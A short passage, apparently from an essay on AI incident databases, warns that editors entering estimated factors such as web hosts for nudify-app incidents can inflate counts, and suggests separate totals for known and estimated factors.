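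Guesses can also come to be treated as data, as can happen when AcciMap analysts copy factors from a checklist. If editors enter "web host: estimated" in 300 records because most nudify apps have one, a later researcher may report that web hosts contributed to 300 incidents. Besides requiring evidence from the case itself, editors could publish separate totals for known and estimated factors. The web host in the office example would then not have been counted as a known contributor.
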